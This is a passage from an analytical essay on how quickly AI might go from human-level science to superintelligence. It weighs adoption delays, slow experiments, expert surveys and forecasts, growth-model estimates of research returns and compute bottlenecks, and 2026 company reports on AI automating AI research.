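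Each stage has its own causes of delay. Narayanan told O'Reilly that companies were still early in product development because people expect software to do the same thing every time and language models are unreliable. A Jotwell review of the two authors' work summarises their view that most advances in generative AI so far count as invention, with a little product development, and that widespread adoption is still distant.

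Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison is electric power. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners rearranged buildings and jobs designed around a central steam engine. Better motors would not have shortened the delay much. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades for similar reasons.

They also think "superintelligence" is a poor measure of what AI could do to the world. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better technology and institutions. Comparing an AI with an unaided human is therefore misleading, since its rivals would be people who have AI of their own. On this view, a machine could score far above any human on every test and still achieve little until people gave it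 money, equipment and permission to act.

The essay's argument concerns what happens after a model exists, so one model's strong or weak performance is little evidence for or against it. Readers often take the essay to be a forecast that AI itself will stop improving, a reading Narayanan and Kapoor reject in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They found it strange that interest in the essay rose after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025.

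This also limits what the argument can show about the second interval. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from "impacts arrive gradually" that AI is continuous with past technologies, when impacts might arrive gradually only at first. Unlike most adopters, an AI company can also use a new model in its own research without persuading customers or waiting for a regulator, so the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are shortest in the work that would lead to superintelligence.

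They could answer that a superintelligence inside one company would still have little power over the outside world. That answer depends on whether the superintelligence would need people's cooperation to act, and Yudkowsky thinks it would not.

A single forecast can also combine fast AI progress with slow adoption. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives an even chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034. He gives a 25% chance that such AI would take less than three years to actually be doing half of those jobs, and a 50% chance that it would take less than ten. By comparison, he says, personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He doesn't give a 75% figure, because he thinks other changes would by then have made the idea of adoption obsolete.

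### Broad automation without a burst of research

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, who have all worked at the research organisation Epoch AI, expect AI to transform the economy but doubt that AI research will lead the change. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett criticise the popular view that AI will matter mainly by speeding up research. They attribute versions of this view to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

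Part of their evidence is historical. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, which summarises and criticises the essay, reports their estimate that research and development has contributed only about 20% of labour productivity growth. If output per worker grows 2% a year, research then accounts for 0.4 points of that. Were AI to make research's contribution ten times as large, growth would rise to 5.6%, and output per worker would still take almost 13 years to double. Using AI to replace workers directly could raise growth far more. Today an economy that builds more machines eventually runs short of people to use them, but if machines could also do those people's work, each year's output could buy both more machines and more of the labour needed to run them.

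Standard growth theory supports this. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that many models in which AI can do every task produce growth of at least 20% a year. It adds that most work on explosive growth ignores the practical constraints on running an AI laboratory, while most economists who study AI leave out recursive self-improvement.

The historical share is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from a period when research effort grew slowly. If AI multiplied research's contribution by a hundred instead of ten, the same calculation would give growth of about 42%. The share also measures economic value rather than what AI can do. Research on AI could add almost nothing to economic output for two years and then produce a superintelligence.

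*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI may automate much ordinary work before it automates research. It lists what a researcher's job requires besides reasoning: acting on one's own initiative, handling images and other kinds of input, and staying coherent over long projects. An AI that could do all this could also do most other jobs.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) agrees with Kokotajlo and Lifland that AI may automate AI research early, and gives the further reason that the work has many clear measures of success. Some research staff at the leading companies already delegate all their coding to AI. The paper also reports evidence for Erdil and Barnett's view. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days, and models with high benchmark scores don't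 always make people more productive.

The three also disagree about the length of the first interval. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu put the full automation of remote work at about 2045 or later. Erdil says that Hanson's preferred method, extrapolating from the share of the economy AI has automated so far, would give an answer of centuries. He and Besiroglu reject both that method and the extrapolation of recent benchmark trends to 2027 or 2030. They prefer to ask how many core abilities AI still lacks and how long each might take to develop. Counting abilities also requires a lot of judgement. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's estimate for large economic effects as 30 to 35 years or more and Barnett's as 10 to 15, although the two share most of their premises.

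The second interval could still be short. Erdil and Besiroglu don't expect an intelligence explosion, but they expect a fully automated economy to double every year or two. That growth would multiply the stock of chips and laboratories within a few years, giving AI research far more resources even if software improvements alone never led to runaway progress.

### The limit from slow experiments

Amdahl's law also applies to research that has to wait for physical processes. If a fraction f of a project's time can't be shortened and everything else goes s times as fast, the whole project goes 1/(f + (1 − f)/s) times as fast. When a fifth of the time is fixed, doing the rest ten times as fast makes the project 3.6 times as fast, and doing it a hundred times as fast makes the project 4.8 times as fast. Even if the rest took no time, the project would be only five times as fast.

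In drug development the fixed part is usually larger. A hypothetical programme might spend four years finding a compound and testing it in the laboratory, seven years on human trials, and one year on regulatory review. An AI that did the first stage a hundred times as fast would cut the total from 12 years to about eight, making the programme only 1.5 times as fast. If three of the trial years went on planning, recruiting patients and analysing results, and AI eliminated those too, the programme would take about five years and be 2.4 times as fast. The other four years of the trials would remain, because researchers have to wait to see what happens to the patients.

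In a materials programme, AI could shorten the testing itself. Suppose a programme lasts ten years and spends two of them making samples and testing how they age, in eight rounds of three months, with each round depending on the last. If that fifth of the programme stays fixed, AI can make the whole programme at most five times faster. But if AI chooses experiments so well that two rounds are enough, testing takes six months and the limit rises to twenty times. Running several tests at once also saves time when none depends on another's result, and a good enough simulation could replace some tests.

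Kokotajlo and Lifland's point that research isn't a fixed list of tasks also applies here, but that flexibility helps more in some fields than in others. A simulation of how a metal ages can draw on well-understood physics, but a simulation of a new drug in a human body has to be checked against slow trials before anyone should trust it.

Running projects in parallel also produces more results, but the first one doesn't arrive any sooner. A hundred four-year trials run at the same time give a hundred answers after four years, provided there are enough patients and hospitals. A field could therefore become much more than five times as productive while each project still took years. This is a reason to expect a long wait for cures and new materials, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress across science as a whole.

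The argument from slow experiments applies least to AI research, which needs few physical trials and is limited mainly by computing power. Superintelligence could therefore arrive while the first drugs designed by human-level AI were still in trials. Slow experiments would then delay its uses in medicine and manufacturing without delaying its arrival by much.

### What could stretch the second interval itself

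The second interval can last decades only if AI progress slows down after AI can do science. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, examines how this could happen. It defines superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people, which is a higher bar than the weak sense. It leaves open whether the world will be transformed over months or shift slowly over decades.

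They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Each year, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, investment in hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about three. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. They point out that if each equal step in ability takes exponentially more effective compute, exponential growth in compute yields only steady progress.

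Any slowdown in compute growth would then directly lengthen the second interval. Suppose, for illustration, that getting from par-human STEM AI to superintelligence takes 10,000 times as much effective compute.

| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Time to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, investment and algorithms | ×11.25 | 3.8 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | ×4.5 | 6.1 years |
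| Hardware only | ×1.5 | 22.7 years |

Investment can't grow by a factor of 2.5 every year for long, but an end to that growth alone would delay superintelligence by only a couple of years. The transition would take decades only if progress in algorithms stopped as well, or if the gap were much wider than 10,000-fold. It would be odd for algorithms to stop improving just when companies could run huge numbers of AI researchers, unless the remaining ideas were very hard to find or very expensive to test. Genewein and colleagues expect some friction to slow growth eventually, as it does in other natural systems, but they say nobody knows when the slowdown will begin.

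### What researchers and forecasters expect

Surveys come closer than most of these arguments to estimating the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. In an early survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050 and expected superintelligence less than 30 years later.

AI Impacts has since asked a similar question repeatedly. Respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then give the chance that, within two years and within thirty years of that point, there will be machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions". A note in brackets explains this as vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. The median answers have hardly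 moved:

| Edition | Within two years | Within thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 10% | 60% |
| 2023 | 10% | 60% |

The first two editions surveyed people who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) had 738 responses, or 17% of those contacted. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), conducted in October 2023, covered six venues and had 2,778 responses, or 15%, but only 282 people answered this question. AI Impacts ran a fourth edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the fourth edition, says the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2047 to 2042, but gives no figure for what happens after that.

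Interpolating linearly between the two medians for 2023 gives a 50% chance about 24 years after high-level machine intelligence, or about 17 years on a logarithmic scale. These estimates are rough because the medians may come from different people, but they make the typical respondent one of the few sources to suggest a gap of decades.

The survey's starting point is a machine that does every task better than people, including surgery and house wiring. That is well beyond par-human STEM AI, where the second interval begins, so the full interval could be longer than these answers suggest. But AI could also become superintelligent at cognitive work before robots could wire a house, in which case the interval would end before the survey's starting point.

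The note about cost is a larger problem. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, which would make it 16 times cheaper after two years and about a million times cheaper after ten. Robots would not get cheaper that fast, but if computing costs kept falling at anything like this rate, machines that already outperformed people would become "vastly cheaper" well within thirty years. Respondents who gave only a 60% chance either expected the fall in cost to stop or paid little attention to the note.

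Answers to these surveys also depend heavily on wording. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the 2023 respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047, but gave the same odds for every occupation only by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, and nobody knows what explains the gap of about 70 years. A similar change of wording might move the answers about superintelligence just as far.

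Katja Grace, who led the surveys, defends their sampling in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, noting that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. She still calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable. Only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The survey is good evidence that AI researchers have not generally expected superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, but weak evidence about how long it will take.

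Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect a much shorter gap. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked them how long it would take to get from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. The median forecast was 42.2 months in November 2024 (283 forecasters), 29.9 months in July 2025 (320), and 32.6 months in October 2025 (332). The July forecast gave a 25% chance of less than about eight months and a 25% chance of more than ten years, including a 12% chance of more than fifty years.

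A related Metaculus question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), concerns the time from weak AGI to a superintelligent "oracle". The median forecast was 19.1 months in February 2025 and 22.4 months that October.

Metaculus's "weak AGI" is a low bar, based on tests such as school mathematics and an old video game. Some of the 32.6 months would probably pass before AI could match a working scientist, so the implied time from that point to superintelligence is even shorter. These forecasters choose to take part and are probably more interested in AI than the average conference author. They also get almost no feedback, because the question is scheduled to resolve in 2200.

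Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the newest poll, a survey of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. About 22% said AGI already exists, which the survey defined as AI at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Only 6% said superintelligence does. About one in six therefore seem to believe that AI is somewhere between the two, although a well-trained person is a lower standard than a scientist who does original work.

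## How strongly does AI research feed on itself?

The length of the second interval depends heavily on the strength of the feedback loop in recursive self-improvement, and disagreement about that strength is part of why some people expect months and others expect decades. Better AI software lets the same chips do more research, but research gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. Economists have a standard model for weighing these two effects.

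### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Applied to AI, the model says that the growth rate of the software level, A, is proportional to S^λ · A^(−β). Here A is how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do, and S is research input, such as the number of researchers.

The exponent λ measures how well research divides among many people. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace. If it is 0.5, doubling them raises the pace by only 41%, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast each time software doubles.

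The return to research effort, r = λ/β, is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. With human researchers, S rises only when companies hire more people. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the quality of the software doubles the research labour, so S rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(β(r−1)), and each doubling takes 2^(−β(r−1)) times as long as the one before.

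In the table, β is 1 and the first doubling takes four months. The last column uses the earlier illustration, in which superintelligence requires 10,000 times the effective compute of par-human STEM AI. With fixed chips, all of that gain has to come from software.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for a 10,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 3.0 months | 1.3 months | 0.3 months | 16 months |
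| 1.0 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 4.4 years |
| 0.7 | 4.9 months | 9.2 months | 26 months | 21 years |

At r = 1.4, each doubling takes about a quarter less time than the last. The times add up to 4/(1 − 0.758), or about 16.5 months, at which point software in the model becomes infinitely good. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last, so software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. Researchers call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion because it needs no additional chips.

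Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λ. If β is 1, an r of 1.4 implies a λ of 1.4. This generously assumes that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace. With the same r, the times add up to 22 months if λ is 1 and 36 months if λ is 0.6.

In Christiano's illustration, research speed doubles after twelve months, then after six more, then after three more. This pattern fits the model for any r above 1, because the time left before the model reaches infinity is inversely proportional to the current growth rate, so each doubling of speed takes half the remaining time.

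### What stops the explosion

The model reaches infinity because it wrongly assumes that r stays the same however good software becomes. A fixed set of chips can perform only so many operations per second, and every task needs some minimum number of them, so there is a limit to how much better software can make those chips perform. Developers also need time to train and test each new system, so doublings can't keep getting shorter.

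Davidson and Houlden (2025) try to estimate how far AI software is from its limit in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They start from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. If the first AI that can automate AI research takes 10²⁸ operations to train, software could improve 10,000-fold before AI learned as efficiently as people do.

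Davidson and Houlden think people are far from the limit too. A human brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in thirty years, much less than a language model of that size would need for efficient training. An expert also spends only part of each day learning things relevant to the job. They put the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated AI researcher, and say that this estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

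In the model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. From the median starting value of 1.2, r drops below 1, and progress stops accelerating, after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. If the limit is twelve orders of magnitude away, this happens after a hundredfold gain.

Much of the speed in their results comes from the initial jump at automation, before r has time to matter. Like Kokotajlo and Lifland, they consider a 900-fold increase in research labour, from 30 times as many researchers working 30 times as fast. They guess that this makes software progress 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32. One supporting calculation assumes that labour and computing power contribute equally and that λ is 0.6. The higher working speed then multiplies the pace of progress by 5.5 and the extra researchers multiply it by 2.8, for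 a total of about 15.

If software was doubling every three months, an eightfold speed-up shortens the doubling time to about eleven days. Even if r is only 0.7, the model gives about 15 doublings in the first year, compared with four at the old pace, using median values for the other inputs and no upper limit. Progress can therefore be very fast for a year even when r is below 1 and the acceleration can't sustain itself.

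Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that they compress more than ten. They define a year of progress as a year at the recent pace, with better software and more chips each contributing half.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from historical data. If software efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. For example, r is 1 if software efficiency and the number of researchers both triple every year. It is difficult to decide what to count as software progress and as research input.

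*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) tests several statistical methods for estimating r. American productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research input grew by 5.15%, which implies an r of 0.27. A fuller statistical fit gave about 0.25. The estimate was 0.83 for Stockfish, a chess program with frequent published improvements, and about 1.4 for computer vision. Software research therefore seems to yield much higher returns than research in the economy as a whole.

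Erdil and colleagues also explain why these estimates are unreliable. For chess, one could measure research effort by counting only the people who work on the best programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrower count usually grows faster in a new field because it starts from a lower base, and faster growth in the count lowers the estimate of r. In the American data, research and productivity rise so closely together that 67 years of figures are about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent observations. The data also could not rule out, at the usual significance level, that the measured research had no effect on productivity.

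Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took a range of 1 to 4 from several areas of software. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they argue that feedback could therefore overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden later started from the figure for computer vision and adjusted it for what would differ once AI did the research:

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
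|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines with easy gains to find | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as the field matures | 1.2 |

They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r. The final value is sensitive to the first adjustment, which doubles the estimate. The factor of two is a compromise between two weak kinds of evidence: small machine learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. If the later steps stay in proportion, 1.7 gives a final r of about 1.0, where the loop barely sustains itself, and 2.5 gives 1.5, where it clearly accelerates.

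A newer estimate comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, argues that the efficiency of running a model matters more here than the efficiency of training it, because it determines how many AI researchers fit on the chips. He combines four estimates of how fast efficiency improves and divides the result by the growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing each of the four separately shows how much they disagree:

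| Evidence | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to run a model at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2× | 1.4 |
| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7× | 1.2 |
| Computing needed to train a vision model to a fixed standard | 2.5× | 1.1 |
| Language model improvements that work at any scale | 1.1× | 0.1 |

The last row comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old models with and without specific innovations. They accounted for a total efficiency gain of 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help mainly in large training runs contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6. If most improvements need ever larger runs, a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips could stall almost immediately.

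*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they kept building larger machines. With a fixed number of chips, they might have looked for different improvements. We can't tell from history, because the leading developers have never had to work for long with a fixed amount of computing power.

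The published estimates compare as follows:

| Source | Data | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | American productivity | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
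| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Four efficiency trends | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most central estimates for AI software are a little above 1, but they are not independent. Tadepalli, for example, uses the same nine-month doubling time for computer vision as Davidson and Houlden. Most ranges also include values below 1, so the evidence does not establish whether the true value is above or below 1.

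### Tasks that only people can do

All these estimates treat research labour as a single quantity. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Likewise, running more copies of an AI system that is a mediocre researcher may not make up for what it can't do.

In his own model, an explosion therefore requires AI to need less computing power to run and also to take over more of the tasks in AI research. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people end up limiting the pace, and if it only takes over more tasks, the same chips are spread more thinly across them. Each kind of progress has its own return to research effort, and both returns must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur.

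Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the second return from "time horizons". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Since 2023 the longest horizon has doubled about every 131 days. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. Three doublings would leave about 7% of that work.

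He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. This gives a return of 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22), compared with 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

The figure for capability assumes that AI can do every research task up to some length and none beyond it. This is a strong assumption, because choosing a promising question might take an expert ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. The model also omits the computing power that experiments use, which makes an explosion look too likely. It leaves out the possibility that better-than-human judgement about what to try could drive an explosion, which makes one look too unlikely.

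### The limit from computing power

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Whether AI can get round this need depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is zero, research needs them in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. If it is above 1, enough of either can make up for a shortage of the other.

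If labour and computing power carry equal weight in the usual formula and the elasticity σ is below 1, unlimited labour with fixed computing power multiplies research output by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)). The last column shows the effect of Davidson and Houlden's 900-fold increase in labour with the same weights.

| Elasticity | Most that unlimited labour can add | With 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
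| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 16× | 8× |
| 0.9 | 512× | 16× |
| 1 | no limit | 30× |

If the elasticity is below 1, even a generous limit on research output gives a burst of progress instead of an explosion. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and software would double in four months at the old level of research output. At an elasticity of 0.8, unlimited AI labour cuts the first doubling to about a week. But research output can't rise any further, and ideas keep getting harder to find, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. By the fifth, a doubling takes four months, as it did at the old level of research output. The first four doublings would improve software 16-fold in under four months, which is dramatic but far short of 10,000-fold.

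Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected figures on staff, wages, computing prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing power gets cheaper relative to wages, companies that can easily replace workers with computing power should buy much more of it per worker. The four companies did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, well above 1.

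Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments at the scale of the most advanced models instead of raw computing power. Each operation became cheaper, but these models grew so quickly that a full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Counted this way, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thought achieves nothing without extra experiments.

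If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires only that r be above 1. If it is below 1, an explosion requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. There are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff figures include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on computing power for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Both results could be wrong if the true fraction changed over time, though a constant fraction other than a third would do no harm. The second result is especially likely to be affected, because it estimates how much the number of full-scale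 experiments matters, and the assumption keeps that number constant.

People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments on the same chips. This holds if they can keep testing models of the same ability, but if every test has to match the latest model, the number of full-scale tests stays the same, because better algorithms improve the test and the model together.

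Small experiments could help get around this limit. If a test at a thousandth of full scale predicts the full-scale result, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full-scale experiment. AI that learned to predict from ever smaller tests would keep pushing the limit back, though a fixed advantage wouldn't remove it. Davidson and Houlden add that full-scale experiments matter less for improvements made after the main training run. Their model sets the elasticity at exactly 1, so a shortage of computing power slows progress but never caps it.

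Sceptics such as Erdil and Barnett answer that even well-chosen ideas eventually need expensive tests. They get some support from an Epoch AI estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. That shows companies value experiments highly, but it doesn't show how well abundant AI labour could replace experiments.

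To find out how strongly AI research feeds on itself, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Varying the amount of AI labour would be cheaper than varying the number of people. The cheapest method is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

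### The strength of the loop in 2026

Most of the evidence about AI's current contribution to AI research comes from the companies that sell AI. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads". According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic estimated that Claude, supervised by people, led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. It used its own models to make the ratings and published only totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

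A share of the work also has to be converted into a gain in speed. Under Amdahl's law, removing 26% of the work would make the whole job 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger if Claude did its part better than people had, or smaller if supervision took up much of the time saved.

Anthropic's other figures point the same way. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding tool, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. Discoveries need not increase as much as code output, however. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* offers a more direct measure by comparing research decisions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, one Claude model made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

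In "Research acceleration", published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the direction. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

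The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart reproduced by Willison (2026). That would pay for four hours of skilled human work at $150 an hour, a rate METR has used. But spending measures how much researchers use AI rather than the results they get, and the writer Ramez Naam, in "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" (September 2026), reads OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat.

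An outside test also found little progress on a hard problem. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, The Decoder reports. METR had six AI models start from a version that people had already improved 78 times, with a budget of up to $10,000 each. The models made only small contributions. At the estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced an improvement of about 4%.

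Researchers can use AI heavily and still see small gains if it makes the easy improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot in an orchard that quickly picks every apple within reach, then has little to do until somebody builds a taller robot. An early burst of discoveries would therefore be weak evidence that the pace will last.

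### Is the loop self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues combine the available evidence into one condition. Three quantities must multiply to more than 1: the return to research effort, the gain in capability from better software, and the gain in research effort from greater capability. They set the return to research effort at 1, because both software efficiency and research input were roughly tripling each year.

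One calculation measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, those 4.5 points must also double research effort for the loop to sustain itself. In this calculation, each point then has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

Anthropic's best model gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Early studies found no clear benefit from AI in engineering, but Anthropic's staff later reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold productivity gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The threshold is 15%, which would have required about an elevenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger.

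They expect the fourfold figure to be too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. On the other hand, r may be higher than 1. The same condition shows how high it must be:

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | r needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 2% | 7.3 |
| 2× | 4% | 3.6 |
| 4× | 9% | 1.8 |
| 11× | 15% | 1.0 |

At face value, Anthropic's fourfold gain and Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 for language models would together just meet the condition. Another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, in which software efficiency improves tenfold a year, would also meet it, since it gives an r of 2.1 if research input still triples. But research input is probably growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.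 A gain in staff productivity also overstates the gain in research, because research needs experiments too.

Company spending on running AI researchers provides a separate check. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if companies divide their budgets efficiently, the effect of capability on research depends on this spending. With r at 1 and the values they cite, the loop becomes self-sustaining only if this spending makes up at least half of all research costs. At the less favourable end of their range, the loop would not sustain itself even if running AI researchers made up all research costs. No AI company publishes the share it spends this way.

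A self-sustaining loop might also stay narrow. AI could keep getting better at tasks with quick, clear scores, such as making code run faster, but improve much less at chemistry or at choosing research questions. Some of these gains are also limited. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could make AI software much better without producing par-human STEM AI, so a rapid loop might begin and end within the first interval.

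### What each forecast needs

The table shows how long a 10,000-fold gain in effective compute takes in the same model under different assumptions. In the first three rows β is 1. Where labour can't replace computing power, research output grows only as fast as the stock of chips.

| r | Elasticity | Chips | First software doubling | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | above 1 | fixed | 1 month | 4 months |
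| 1.4 | above 1 | fixed | 4 months | 16 months |
| 0.7 | above 1 | grow 3.3× a year | 4 months | 2 to 3 years |
| 0.7 | well below 1 | grow 3.3× a year | about 10 months | 4.5 years |
| 0.7 | well below 1 | grow 1.5× a year | about 2.4 years | 13 years |

For software improvements alone to take AI from human-level science to superintelligence in a few months, r must be clearly above 1, the elasticity must be at least about 1, and the upper limit must be distant. The published estimates allow this combination but don't favour it. The transition could still be that fast if crossing Yudkowsky's threshold suddenly changed these values. The values could also be quite different for Byrnes's brain-like AI, since nearly all the data on r come from existing kinds of software.

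Christiano's takeoff of one or two years requires weaker feedback. Companies that earn more from AI can buy more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of 3.3 a year. With growth like that, progress doesn't fade even if r is below 1. If labour can easily replace computing power, software settles into a steady growth rate of r/(1 − r) times that of the chips. At r = 0.7, software grows 2.3 times as fast as the chip stock on a logarithmic scale.

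Erdil and Barnett can be right that there will be no software explosion only if either r or the elasticity is below 1. For the interval to last decades, there would also have to be a sharp slowdown in the supply of chips.

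## Does progress come in jumps?

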